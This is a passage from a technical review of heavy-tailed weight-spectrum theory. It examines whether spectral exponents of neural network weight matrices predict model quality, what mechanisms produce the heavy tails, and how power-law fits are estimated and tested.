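In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this comparison with the original versions of three families of image classifiers. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with test accuracy. A correlation of −1 means that models with smaller values of the measure were always more accurate.

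| Family | Sum of squared weights | Largest eigenvalue | α̂ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| VGG | −0.90 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| All three together | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.87 | 0.54 |

If smaller exponents go with better models, the last column should be negative. It is negative only for the ResNets, and among the VGG models a larger α almost always meant higher accuracy. α̂ predicted accuracy very well, but so did the largest eigenvalue, which is part of its formula. In all three families, better models tended to have smaller top eigenvalues, which conflicts with Martin and Hinrichs's statement that they tend to have larger ones.

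The metric α̂ ranked newer models less well. Across the ResNets, its correlation with accuracy was −1.00 for the original weights but only −0.20 for the current ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these models so heavily that the weights are in some sense over-regularized.

The newer models also show a version of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses the relationship found within them. The correlation between α̂ and accuracy was negative in five of seven families but +0.53 across all the models. This can happen if the families with higher α̂ are also more accurate for other reasons, such as better architecture or training. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge the same problem for the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Correlations within a family avoid this problem, but they involve few models. For example, the collection contains only two Wide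 ResNets, so their correlation has to be 1 or −1 unless the two are tied.

### A Bayesian account of heaviness

Wilson and colleagues looked for a statistical reason why spectra should predict quality. They treated the last layer of a network as a linear regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. A standard Bayesian score for such features is the probability of the training data, averaged over all possible last-layer weights. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, so a lower free energy indicates better features.

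Calculating the free energy normally requires the training data. If the network fits the data exactly, with the smallest last-layer weights that can do so, the free energy depends on those weights alone, apart from terms that are the same for every model trained on the same data. With the best choice of scale for the prior, it is

F = constant + ½ ln(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean. For the small weight matrix with eigenvalues 45 and 5, A is 25 and G is 15, so the second term is 0.26. If both eigenvalues were 25, it would be zero.

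Among current image classifiers, the free energy predicted accuracy better than the HT-SR measures did, with a correlation of −0.71 across families. It failed for vision transformers and for models that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the last layer. For language models, the correlation was −0.66 in the Pythia series and −0.77 in Qwen3.5. With only six models in each series, a quantity unrelated to accuracy would do at least as well about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5.

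The formula does not favour heavy tails. If the whole spectrum follows a power law, the second term is 0.04 at α = 4, 0.10 at α = 3 and 0.48 at α = 2.2, and it grows without bound as α approaches two. Wilson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distributions, a family of heavy-tailed spectra they use to model trained weights. Within this family, the free energy is lowest in the limit where the spectrum becomes the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, as in an untrained network. They point out that an untrained network generally cannot fit a complex training set, so on their account a trained network's spectrum is only as heavy-tailed as fitting the data requires.

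They also derive an optimal heaviness, which is different from an optimal α. Two parameters, κ and β, control the shape of their distributions, whose tails eventually fall exponentially. They define heaviness as the ratio κ/β, which is proportional to the mean eigenvalue when the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, so the optimum mainly concerns the overall size of the weights. They observe that the optimum is one under one normalization of the ratio and two under another. The second value would match HT-SR's exponent, but the match means little because it depends on the normalization.

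Their test of this optimum on image classifiers is partly circular. They plot test error against heaviness during training and find the lowest error at the predicted optimum. But the prediction depends on the scale of the prior, which they set using the weights from the moment of lowest test error. Their formulas then put the optimum at that moment. When they instead set the scale from the current weights throughout training, the free energy correlated very poorly with test error. They list the need to tune the scale afterwards as a limitation.

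The Pythia models do not have this problem, because either way of setting the scale works for them. As κ increased, their test error fell and their heaviness stayed near the optimum. At a fixed ratio, increasing κ moves the spectrum towards the Marchenko–Pastur law, so in this model the language models improved as their tails became lighter, whereas HT-SR associates improvement with heavier tails.

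### Prediction and correlation

Successful prediction of accuracy would support the correlation reading if α outperformed measures that ignore how the weights are arranged. The sum of squared weights is such a measure, because shuffling a matrix does not change it. In the three older families of image classifiers, it predicted accuracy about as well as α̂ and much better than α. The size of the weights was therefore enough to rank these models well, without any information about correlation.

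Wilson and colleagues also trained a ResNet to memorize randomly permuted labels for the training photographs, so a picture of a ship might be labeled "frog". The network could not learn anything from these labels that would help it classify new pictures. The group's heavy-tailed distributions still fitted the weight spectrum well, and the free energy still correlated with the test error (0.82). A heavy tail therefore does not require a real relationship between pictures and labels. The photographs were unchanged, though, so correlations among their pixels could still have shaped the weights.

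α still has practical uses. Researchers have used it to choose a separate learning rate for each layer and to decide how many weights to remove from each. These methods compare layers within a single network, which avoids the differences between model families that complicate comparisons of whole models. They need α to indicate which layers have trained more than others, and it could do so whether the tail comes from correlation, noise during training or a few large weights. As Hadfield notes, researchers do not yet fully understand why training produces heavy tails.

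## Trained weight matrices: where the tail comes from

When researchers have shuffled the weights of a well-trained layer, the heavy tail of its spectrum has disappeared, so independent heavy-tailed weights are probably not the cause. Other possible causes are that the rows of the matrix differ in magnitude, that the weights reflect correlations in the training data, or that the training algorithm produces the tail by itself. Small networks have developed heavy tails with neither correlated inputs nor gradient noise, so neither is necessary.

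### What shuffling removes

The shuffle test randomly permutes all the entries of a weight matrix and recomputes the spectrum. If the weights were independent draws from one distribution, like the entries of a Lévy matrix, shuffling would make no systematic difference. The original matrix would have a larger top eigenvalue than all of 99 shuffled copies only 1% of the time.

Martin and Hinrichs applied the test to a fully connected layer of VGG16, a network from 2014. The layer's original spectrum had a very heavy tail, but after shuffling, the spectrum followed the Marchenko–Pastur law.

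Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, measured how well the law fits the shuffled weights of the digit network whose accuracy collapses long after grokking. Before grokking, the cumulative spectrum of the shuffled first layer differed from the law by at most 1.2 percentage points. After the collapse, the difference was 30 points, and nine eigenvalues lay well above the noise edge. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but eigenvalues are not independent, so Prakash and Martin also compared the spectra with those of 1,000 Gaussian matrices of the same shape. They found no significant departure from the law before grokking or at peak accuracy.

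The eigenvalues that survive shuffling are the correlation traps from Prakash and Martin's earlier paper. After the collapse, the whole network had about 38 traps, averaged over 50 shuffles. Subtracting each layer's mean weight left 36, so a nonzero mean was not the main cause. Setting an equal number of the largest weights to zero left 23. Prakash and Martin conclude that the cause is more complex than the largest weights alone. Large weights could still explain the result if there were more of them than were removed, because removing the largest lowers the variance, and therefore the noise edge, so the next-largest can stand out.

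### Histograms of individual weights

Ding's *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) fitted a Weibull distribution to the sizes of individual weights in 12 language models from seven families. The fitted shape parameter is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights and exactly 1 for Laplace weights. In the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, the median shapes were between 1.186 and 1.204, so these weights are much closer to Gaussian than to Laplace, although Martin and Hinrichs report that a Laplace distribution almost always fits. Query and key matrices, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, were further from the Gaussian value, typically by 0.07.

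Ding's fit leaves out the largest and smallest 10% of the weights in each matrix, and isolated large weights appear in the omitted part during training. But the fit still constrains the overall distribution. If all the weights followed a Student distribution with a tail index of 3, the fitted shape would be about 1.08, well outside the range Ding found for feed-forward layers.

Repeated training runs of small networks on handwritten digits also show that training changes more than the histogram. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* found that a simple Gaussian model described the initial weights but fitted poorly after training. A broader family of Gaussian models, in which weights can depend on one another, fitted the general behaviour well throughout training.

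Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, makes light-tailed weights part of the HT-SR account. On this account, the weights should not be strongly heavy-tailed but the eigenvalues should, and the combination is a signature of a strongly correlated system near criticality. The combination does imply dependence if all the rows and columns have the same scale. To see how much, take a square matrix with N columns and rescale it so that WᵀW has ones on its diagonal. Its other entries c_jk are then the cosines of the angles between columns, and

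Σ λ_k² = N + Σ_{j≠k} c_jk².

For N independent columns, the typical cosine between two columns is 1/√N, or 0.03 when N is 1,000, and the mean squared eigenvalue is about 2. If the eigenvalues of a 1,000-column matrix instead fall as 1/rank, so that α is 2, the mean squared eigenvalue rises to about 29 and the typical cosine to 0.17. The columns are then clearly dependent as a group, although any two of them are still only weakly correlated.

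### Rows and columns of unequal scale

Unequal scales can produce a tail without any such alignment. Suppose, as in the Student ensemble of stock returns, that the entries are independent but each row has its own scale, and that the scales follow a power law with tail index μ. The spectrum then has a tail with α = 1 + μ/2. Columns of unequal scale have the same effect.

As with the Student returns, a full shuffle removes most of this tail when α is above two. For example, in a matrix with 1,000 rows of 1,000 Gaussian entries, an average variance of one, and row scales with μ = 3, so that α is 2.5, about nine eigenvalues lie above 9 and the largest is typically around 35. After a full shuffle, usually at most one eigenvalue lies above 9, and the largest is around 7. The VGG16 result therefore shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but it does not show that the columns are correlated.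 Since most fitted exponents are above two, the same ambiguity affects most trained layers.

Trained networks have rows of unequal scale. In a feed-forward layer of a Qwen model, Ding traced an excess of very small weights largely to intermediate channels in which training had suppressed all the weights together. These small rows show that the assumption of equal scales can fail, although they do not produce large eigenvalues.

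A histogram of all the weights gives a partial check. If the row scales have a power-law tail, the pooled weights have one with the same index, so for a spectrum with α = 2.5 the weights would have a tail index of 3. A short tail is harder to rule out, because eigenvalues spanning a factor of ten require row scales spanning only a factor of about 3.2, and Gaussian rows with that range of scales can together resemble a Laplace distribution. Pooled Gaussian rows whose variances follow an exponential distribution have exactly a Laplace histogram.

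More specific tests alter the weights in restricted ways. Shuffling the weights within each row keeps the row's scale but destroys the alignment between columns. The analyst should subtract each row's mean first, since the means survive this shuffle and can produce a large eigenvalue. Giving each weight a random sign, as with the stock returns, removes any alignment but keeps the size of every weight in place. The table shows what should happen to a tail with an exponent above two.

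| Source of the tail | Shuffle all weights | Shuffle within rows | Shuffle within columns | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed independent weights | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Rows of unequal scale | Mostly vanishes | Remains | Mostly vanishes | Remains |
| Columns of unequal scale | Mostly vanishes | Mostly vanishes | Remains | Remains |
| Correlated weights of equal scale | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes |

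For independent weights, the tail in the first row is a finite-size effect that shrinks as the matrix grows. No published study appears to have used within-row shuffles or random signs to explain the tails of trained weights. Both tests would be easy to run, since they need only the weights and take little more computation than the full shuffle.

A tail that remains after the signs of the weights are randomized could still reflect learning. For example, training might enlarge a row because its unit is useful for the task. The tail would then come from the size of the weights, not from correlation between them.

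### Correlation without organization

A tail may vanish under every one of these tests and still have no organization behind it. Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and the columns of U and V are the singular vectors. If the squares of 1,000 singular values fall as 1/rank, and U and V are random rotations, the spectral exponent is two by construction.

The individual weights look almost Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of about 0.2, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. Shuffling the weights or randomizing their signs removes the spectrum's power-law tail. These tests correctly indicate that the weights are dependent, and the columns have the typical cosine of 0.17 calculated above. But the matrix contains no groups of similar units or hierarchy of large and small groups, because its singular vectors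 are random. Replacing a trained layer's singular vectors with random ones would destroy what the layer had learned but leave α unchanged.

Evidence of organization has to come from the singular vectors. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained two-layer networks on artificial tasks whose target depended on only a few input directions. In networks with heavy-tailed spectra, the space spanned by the 100 leading eigenvectors aligned with those directions after training. The baseline for comparison is chance alignment: 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space capture 10% of the squared length of any given vector. Alignment above this baseline is direct evidence that the upper part of the spectrum contains something learned from the task.

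The alignment need not extend to the whole tail. In one example with five target directions, the trained weights had five large outlying eigenvalues and also a heavy-tailed bulk. The five directions naturally explain the outliers, but something else must have spread the remaining eigenvalues.

### Inheritance from the inputs

Training changes a layer's weights by adding up products of its inputs and error signals, so correlations in the inputs affect the weights. Many datasets, including the image collections that Levi and Oz studied, have power-law spectra, and some of that structure could pass to the weights.

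The best-developed theory of inheritance concerns a network's features, which are the outputs of its hidden units, rather than its weights. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) generated data with a power-law covariance spectrum and computed features from them using random, untrained weights. The features kept the power law, which determined how quickly the prediction error fell as the dataset or model grew. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that such features inherit their exponent exactly from the input covariance. The weights in these models are random and have no power law, so a power law in the features does not imply one in the weights.

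A simple example shows what training could add. Suppose a linear layer starts with all its weights at zero and learns a target matrix whose entries are independent, with many more rows than columns. If the inputs have variance λ_k in direction k, gradient descent with learning rate η has learned the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ_k)^t

of the target in that direction after t steps. The corresponding eigenvalue of WᵀW is proportional to the square of this fraction.

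Early in training the fraction is about ηtλ_k, so the eigenvalues of the weights scale as λ_k². If the input spectrum has α = 2, the rank exponent doubles from one to two, and the weights have α = 1.5. Later, the layer finishes learning the directions with large variance, and their eigenvalues become equal. The power law then remains only among directions with small variance, and it eventually disappears. A power law in the data can therefore produce one in the weights, but with a different exponent that changes during training.

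Networks that learn their own features are harder to analyze. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) calls it an open question how training changes an inherited exponent when the features also change. It also reports that responses in the mouse visual cortex kept their power law when the images were whitened, and takes this as evidence that the responses do not simply copy the input spectrum.

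The correlation that weights inherit from the inputs is real, but the network need not have learned it from the task. In the linear example, the target has no structure to learn. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with permuted labels is consistent with the correlation coming from the inputs.

### Inheritance from the target

A tail can also come from the relationship the network is learning, even if the inputs are uncorrelated. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer student network that learns from a teacher network of the same kind. The inputs were independent Gaussian variables, and the hidden units squared their total input. The eigenvalues of the teacher's weight matrix fell with rank i as i^(−γ).

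With enough data, the density of the student's eigenvalues falls as x^(−1−1/γ). A rank exponent of γ corresponds to this density exponent, so the student has recovered the teacher's spectrum. The density exponent is two when γ is one.

With less data and weak regularization, the student has a bulk of small eigenvalues and some large outliers. Defilippis and colleagues show that the bulk corresponds to learned noise and the outliers to learned features. The number of outliers grows as (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs, so doubling the number of learned features at γ = 1 takes four times as much data. With more data, the outliers fill in to form the power-law tail.

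The results rely on equations that have been proved only for the case where the amount of data grows in fixed proportion to the size of the problem. Defilippis and colleagues apply them beyond that case, and their predictions agreed closely with simulations of up to 800 inputs.

This is the clearest case in which the tail of a trained matrix reflects structure learned from the task. It also gives a reason heavier-tailed spectra can accompany better performance, since more outliers mean more learned features. But the model assumes the teacher's power law, and the student reproduces it without either network having to be near a critical point. In a real task, the exponent would depend on how the importance of useful features falls with rank.

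### Multiplicative gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a small batch of examples, so the updates are noisy. Part of this noise multiplies the current weights, which makes training resemble a Kesten process. For a single weight w with input a and target y, one step on the squared error is

w_{t+1} = (1 − ηa²) w_t + ηay.

The factor 1 − ηa² is random because each step uses a different input. If the weight's distribution settles, its tail index μ satisfies E|1 − ηa²|^μ = 1. For Gaussian inputs of variance one, μ is 2 at a learning rate of 0.67 and 4 at a rate of 0.38. At the higher rate, averaging the gradient over two examples instead of one raises μ from 2 to about 3.7. Larger learning rates and smaller batches lower μ, which makes the tail heavier.

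In *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2021) proved results of this kind for linear regression with many weights. With d independent Gaussian inputs of variance one and batches of b examples, the variance of the weights becomes infinite at a learning rate of 2b/(b + d + 1). For 1,000 inputs and batches of 100, this rate is about 0.18. In *Multiplicative Noise and Heavy Tails in Stochastic Optimization*, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2021) extended the argument to a wider class of training algorithms.

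These results describe the distribution of the weights, not the spectrum of a matrix. A large fluctuation can scale all of one unit's weights by the same factor, which gives the matrix rows or columns of unequal scale and α = 1 + μ/2. The units in a layer also train on the same batches, so a random amplification can stretch them all along the same input direction. Noise can therefore create correlation between weights. Randomizing the weights' signs would then remove the tail, even though the correlation came from the order of the training examples and not from the task.

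Several experiments have found heavier-tailed spectra with smaller batches. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney trained a layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs. With batches of 1,000, the spectrum stayed close to that of a random matrix. As batch size decreased, eigenvalues appeared beyond the edge of the bulk, then many spikes appeared, and then the bulk itself became heavier-tailed. With batches of five, many eigenvalues were close to zero. This progression fits the noise explanation, but smaller batches also mean more updates, and neither this result nor the similar one that Martin and Mahoney found separates the two effects.

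Ding's histograms count against the simplest version of the explanation, in which noise gives every weight in a feed-forward layer a heavy-tailed distribution. They do not rule out noise that enlarges a few rows or acts on all the units together.

### Large steps without noise

In *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that weight spectra can become heavy-tailed without gradient noise, which they removed by training two-layer networks on the full dataset at every step. The 2025 version, *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, emphasizes how the learning rate determines the shape of the spectrum early in training.

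The tail begins with a spike, a single eigenvalue well above the range that random weights produce. On its first step, Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves every weight up or down by about the learning rate. If the gradient is close to a product of one pattern over units and one over inputs, the signs of these changes also form such a product, and the changes reinforce one another. In a layer of 1,500 units with 1,000 inputs each and initial weights of variance one, the random weights alone produce eigenvalues of WᵀW/1,000 up to about 4.95. A first step with a learning rate of 0.1 creates an eigenvalue near 18, although it changes each weight by only a tenth of the initial standard deviation and hardly alters the histogram of the weights.

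*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) derives similar spikes above a Marchenko–Pastur bulk for stochastic gradient descent, where the teacher's influence accumulates over many steps. However, a few spikes are not a power law, and the next stage is less well understood.

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measured how many steps a spike takes to spread into a tail. The study comprised 330 runs of two-layer networks, mostly with Adam, on independent Gaussian inputs and full batches. If Δ is the distance of the spike from the noise edge after the first step and d is the number of inputs, the time until a heavy tail appeared was approximately proportional to

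Δ^(−0.626) d^(0.772).

By this formula, doubling the distance shortens the wait by about 35%, and doubling the number of inputs lengthens it by about 71%. The formula accounts for 68% of the variation among the runs that developed a tail.

The target in these runs depended on only one direction in the input, so the many eigenvalues in the tail can hardly correspond to separate features of the task. The inputs were uncorrelated, so input correlations can't explain the tail either. The training algorithm is therefore the most likely source of most of the tail. Liu also found that test error did not fall steadily as the tail became heavier.

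Whether a heavy tail appears depends strongly on the algorithm. Adam and a close variant gave similar results, but ordinary gradient descent never produced a heavy tail at the tested settings, even when it produced a spike. Neither did signGD, which moves every weight by the same amount according to the sign of its gradient. Liu describes Kothapalli and colleagues' earlier results as covering gradient descent as well as Adam, so the two studies seem to differ on whether gradient descent is enough to produce a heavy tail. Different settings or definitions of a heavy tail could explain this. Liu's definition is loose, accepting tail estimates from 1.4 to 3.0 and cumulative distributions that differ from a power law by up to 35 percentage points.

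Liu also proves that Adam's update rule does not by itself spread a spike. If every gradient is a multiple of the same product of two patterns, every update is confined to a single direction and the spike does not spread. For it to spread, the gradients have to change direction during training. Liu's theorem assumes that they do so in a particular way. Measurements support that assumption, but nobody has derived it from the training process.

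### Weaker repulsion between eigenvalues

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney describe heavy-tailed spectra with the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur ensemble, a family of random matrices that does not require heavy-tailed entries. The ensemble changes how strongly eigenvalues repel one another.

In an ordinary random matrix, eigenvalues rarely lie close together. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, rotating their eigenvectors into each other hardly changes the matrix, so few distinct matrices have such a pair. For real Gaussian matrices, the probability of a set of eigenvalues contains the factor

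Π_{i<j} |λ_i − λ_j|,

which is close to zero whenever two of them nearly coincide. If the eigenvectors have less freedom to rotate, this repulsion weakens. The ensemble represents this by raising the factor to a power below one, which shrinks as the matrix grows.

In the extreme case of a diagonal matrix with 1,000 independent Gaussian entries of variance one, the eigenvectors are fixed and the squared singular values are independent. Their mean is one, but the largest is typically about 11. In a full square matrix of Gaussian entries, scaled to the same mean, strong repulsion keeps the squared singular values closer together, and the largest is about 4. The ensemble combines weak repulsion with other assumptions about training to obtain spectra with power-law tails.

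According to Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, three factors contribute to heavy tails: complex correlations in the data, a lower effective temperature during training, and less random eigenvectors. Only the correlations in the data necessarily come from outside training, and they may be among the inputs rather than between the inputs and the labels. Wilson and colleagues fitted the ensemble to the final layers of a ResNet50 image classifier and of the language model Pythia-12B, but even a good fit does not identify which factors contributed to the tail in either network.

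Besides the shape of the spectrum, the model predicts that neighbouring eigenvalues will often lie close together if repulsion is weak enough. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found instead that the bulk of trained spectra was close to the usual predictions for random matrices, with departures mainly at the edges. This is hard to reconcile with weak repulsion throughout the spectrum, although the ensemble could still conveniently describe its overall shape.

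### Experiments that would separate the causes

The tail should respond differently to changes in training depending on whether it comes from the data, gradient noise or large steps. Whitening the inputs removes their correlations, and permuting the labels removes any real relationship between inputs and targets. Using full batches removes gradient noise. Smaller steps reduce both noise and spikes, provided that the number of steps increases to compensate.

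| Main cause of the tail | Whitened inputs | Permuted labels | Full batches | Smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated inputs | Weakens | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Structure in the target | Remains | Weakens | Remains | Remains |
| Gradient noise | Remains | Remains | Vanishes | Weakens |
| Large steps | Remains | Remains | Remains | Weakens |

Published experiments cover parts of this table. Liu's runs combined uncorrelated inputs with full batches, and tails still appeared. Wilson and colleagues' classifier kept its heavy-tailed spectrum with permuted labels. Neither result shows which cause dominates in a large language model, where several could act at once and training normally uses Adam or a similar algorithm. Permuting the labels also makes the gradients noisier, because the network's errors stay larger for longer, and this complicates the comparison with noise.

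Training a network twice could distinguish noise from the other causes without changing the data or the algorithm. Both copies would start from the same weights and train on the same examples, but in different orders. Directions that the data or the target impose should appear among the leading singular vectors of each layer in both copies, while directions that come from gradient noise should differ, even if both copies have the same spectral exponent.

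## Trained weight matrices: whether the tail is a power law

The usual methods for fitting α return an exponent for any set of eigenvalues, whether or not they follow a power law. In the largest layers of older image classifiers, tests have rejected the power law even where the fitted exponent was close to two. In language models, most tests are inconclusive because the layers have too few eigenvalues in their tails for the tests to distinguish a power law from similar curves.

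### How researchers fit α

A simple way to estimate α is to draw a straight line through a log-log histogram. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that such least-squares fits can be badly wrong and give no indication of whether the data follow a power law at all. They use maximum likelihood instead, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n eigenvalues above a cut-off λ_min, the estimate is

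α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).

For example, eigenvalues of 2, 4 and 8 with a cut-off of 1 give an α of 1.72. The Hill estimator, from 1975, applies the same formula to the k largest eigenvalues, with the next largest as the cut-off and k chosen by the analyst. If eigenvalues fall exactly as 1/rank, the top 50 give an α of 2.04.

Clauset and colleagues choose the cut-off from the data. They fit α above each of many candidate cut-offs, measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted power law (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), and keep the cut-off that makes this distance smallest. To test the fit, they simulate samples from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated samples that fit worse than the real data. They also compare the likelihood of the power law with that of other distributions, such as a lognormal.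 Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, point out that the method can reject a power law even when the data come from one.

For independent values, ln(λ/λ_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1). The average of n such values has a relative error of 1/√n, so the standard error of α is about

(α − 1)/√n.

With 50 eigenvalues and α = 2, the standard error is 0.14, and a 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. A fit to 50 eigenvalues therefore leaves the share of the variance held by the top few very uncertain, because that share changes greatly over the interval. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require 400 eigenvalues. The standard error formula leaves out the uncertainty in the cut-off.

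This formula is only a guide, because eigenvalues usually repel one another. In an ordinary random matrix, the number of eigenvalues in a stretch of the spectrum expected to contain ten has a standard deviation of about 0.95, compared with 3.2 for independent values. A fitted α may therefore vary less than the formula predicts. The p-values may also be too high, which favors the power law, because the simulated samples are independent and scatter more widely around the curve. Repulsion is much weaker among the top eigenvalues of a Lévy matrix, which follow its largest independent entries, so the formula should be more accurate there.

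*Diffract* (2026) reports that Martin and Mahoney found in their own tests that maximum likelihood performs well for α between 1.5 and 3.5. This range includes exponents near two, but HT-SR associates well-trained layers with exponents from 2 to 6, so the method may be less reliable in the upper part of that range.

### How many eigenvalues a power law needs

By the rank law, the largest of n eigenvalues in a power-law tail is about n^(1/(α−1)) times the smallest. The table shows this ratio for tails of 100 and 4,096 eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvalues needed to span a factor of 100, the lower end of Sornette's rule of thumb.

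| α | Factor spanned by 100 eigenvalues | Factor spanned by 4,096 eigenvalues | Eigenvalues needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 17 million | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 4,096 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 22 | 256 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 16 | 1,000,000 |

The final layer of a ResNet-18 classifier with 100 categories is a 512 by 100 matrix, so it has only 100 eigenvalues. In the language model LLaMA-7B, the smallest dimension of any weight matrix is 4,096. If the tail contains a tenth of a 4,096-eigenvalue spectrum, its largest eigenvalue is about 410 times its smallest at α = 2, but only about 20 times at α = 3. An exponent near two is therefore much easier to test than the larger exponents typical of trained layers.

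Like a stretched exponential, a lognormal can look much like a power law over a short range. In a lognormal, ln λ is Gaussian, and the density steepens steadily on a log-log plot. If ln λ has a variance of 5, the local exponent might rise from 1.8 to about 2.3 while λ grows tenfold. With 50 eigenvalues, that change is too small to detect reliably.

### The shape of the matrix

The fitted exponent also depends on the matrix's aspect ratio, the ratio of its longer side to its shorter one. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Marchenko–Pastur law. The noise eigenvalues of a square matrix extend down to zero, while those of a long, narrow matrix fall in a narrower band. A narrower band looks like a steeper tail, so the fitted α rises even if training has had no effect.

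The size of the bias follows from the law. The Hill estimator, applied to the upper half of the spectrum of a large matrix of independent Gaussian weights, gives an α of about 2.1 if the matrix is square and about 3.8 if it has the proportions of the 512 by 100 layer. Neither spectrum has a power-law tail, yet an α of 2.1 would look like that of an ideally trained layer.

Choosing the cut-off from the data reduces this problem but does not remove it. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, fitted α to 10,000 random initializations of a 512 by 512 layer. A small but non-negligible share of these untrained matrices had exponents between 2 and 6.

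Hu and colleagues correct for shape by cutting each weight matrix into overlapping submatrices with the same aspect ratio, pooling their eigenvalues, and fitting a single exponent α to the pool. In untrained networks, the older method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, and the final layer's exponent rose as the network got wider. With the correction, all the layers had nearly the same exponent. In two trained classifiers, the correction also lowered the exponents of the 512 by 100 final layers, which had wrongly appeared undertrained.

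The corrected exponents were more useful for pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. Hu and colleagues used α to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B, and a standard method, SparseGPT, to choose which ones. With 80% of the weights removed, the correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4. With 70% removed, perplexity fell from 18.7 to 18.5, which is within the variation between runs. When they used α to set learning rates, the average accuracy of four image classifiers rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

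These results show that matrix shape had distorted earlier comparisons between layers, but not that the corrected α is the true exponent of a power law. In the calculation above, square submatrices of pure noise would still give an α of about 2.1. The pruning results also depended on submatrix size. With 500 by 500 blocks, perplexity at 80% sparsity ranged from 88 to 99, so some settings were worse than no correction.

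### Tests on image classifiers

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested both the bulk and the tail of the spectra of trained weight matrices. They trained three kinds of small network on CIFAR-10 and also used published versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 already trained on ImageNet.

For the bulk, they first rescaled the singular values so that the average gap between neighbours was one everywhere. In a random matrix, the gaps s then approximately follow Wigner's formula,

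p(s) = (πs/2) e^(−πs²/4).

Under this formula, only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for independent values. Thamm and colleagues tested 22 layers and could not reject the formula for any of them. Over longer stretches of the spectrum, the singular values were also about as evenly spread as in a random matrix.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the bulk contains no information, since Levi and Oz found similar spacings in strongly correlated image data. The singular vectors are more informative. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the vectors' components were Gaussian, as Laloux and colleagues had done for stocks, and found that most singular vectors of the fully connected layers were consistent with randomness. The clear exceptions belonged to the largest singular values, which suggests that the networks store what they learn in relatively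 few directions. But Thamm and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss learned information, because a student network that perfectly copied a random teacher would also look random.

Thamm and colleagues examined the tail with a Hill plot, which shows the local slope of the cumulative distribution at each eigenvalue size. A power law appears as a flat stretch, and they found none in a small fully connected network, a small version of AlexNet or AlexNet itself. In the last layer of VGG19, the local exponent α was about two at intermediate sizes but rose to about three among the largest eigenvalues. A single fit to that layer gives 2.07, which does not show this rise.

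They also applied the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to eight layers, using 2,500 simulated samples for each p-value. They rejected the power law if p was below 0.05 or if a truncated power law (a power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off) fitted significantly better.

| Layer | Eigenvalues | Fitted α | p-value | Truncated version significantly better | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
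| Small fully connected network, second layer | 512 | 2.51 | 0.002 | Yes | Rejected |
| Small AlexNet, second convolutional layer | 300 | 2.14 | 0.96 | No | Kept |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.999 | No | Kept |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.001 | No | Rejected |
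| VGG19, second | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | No | Rejected |
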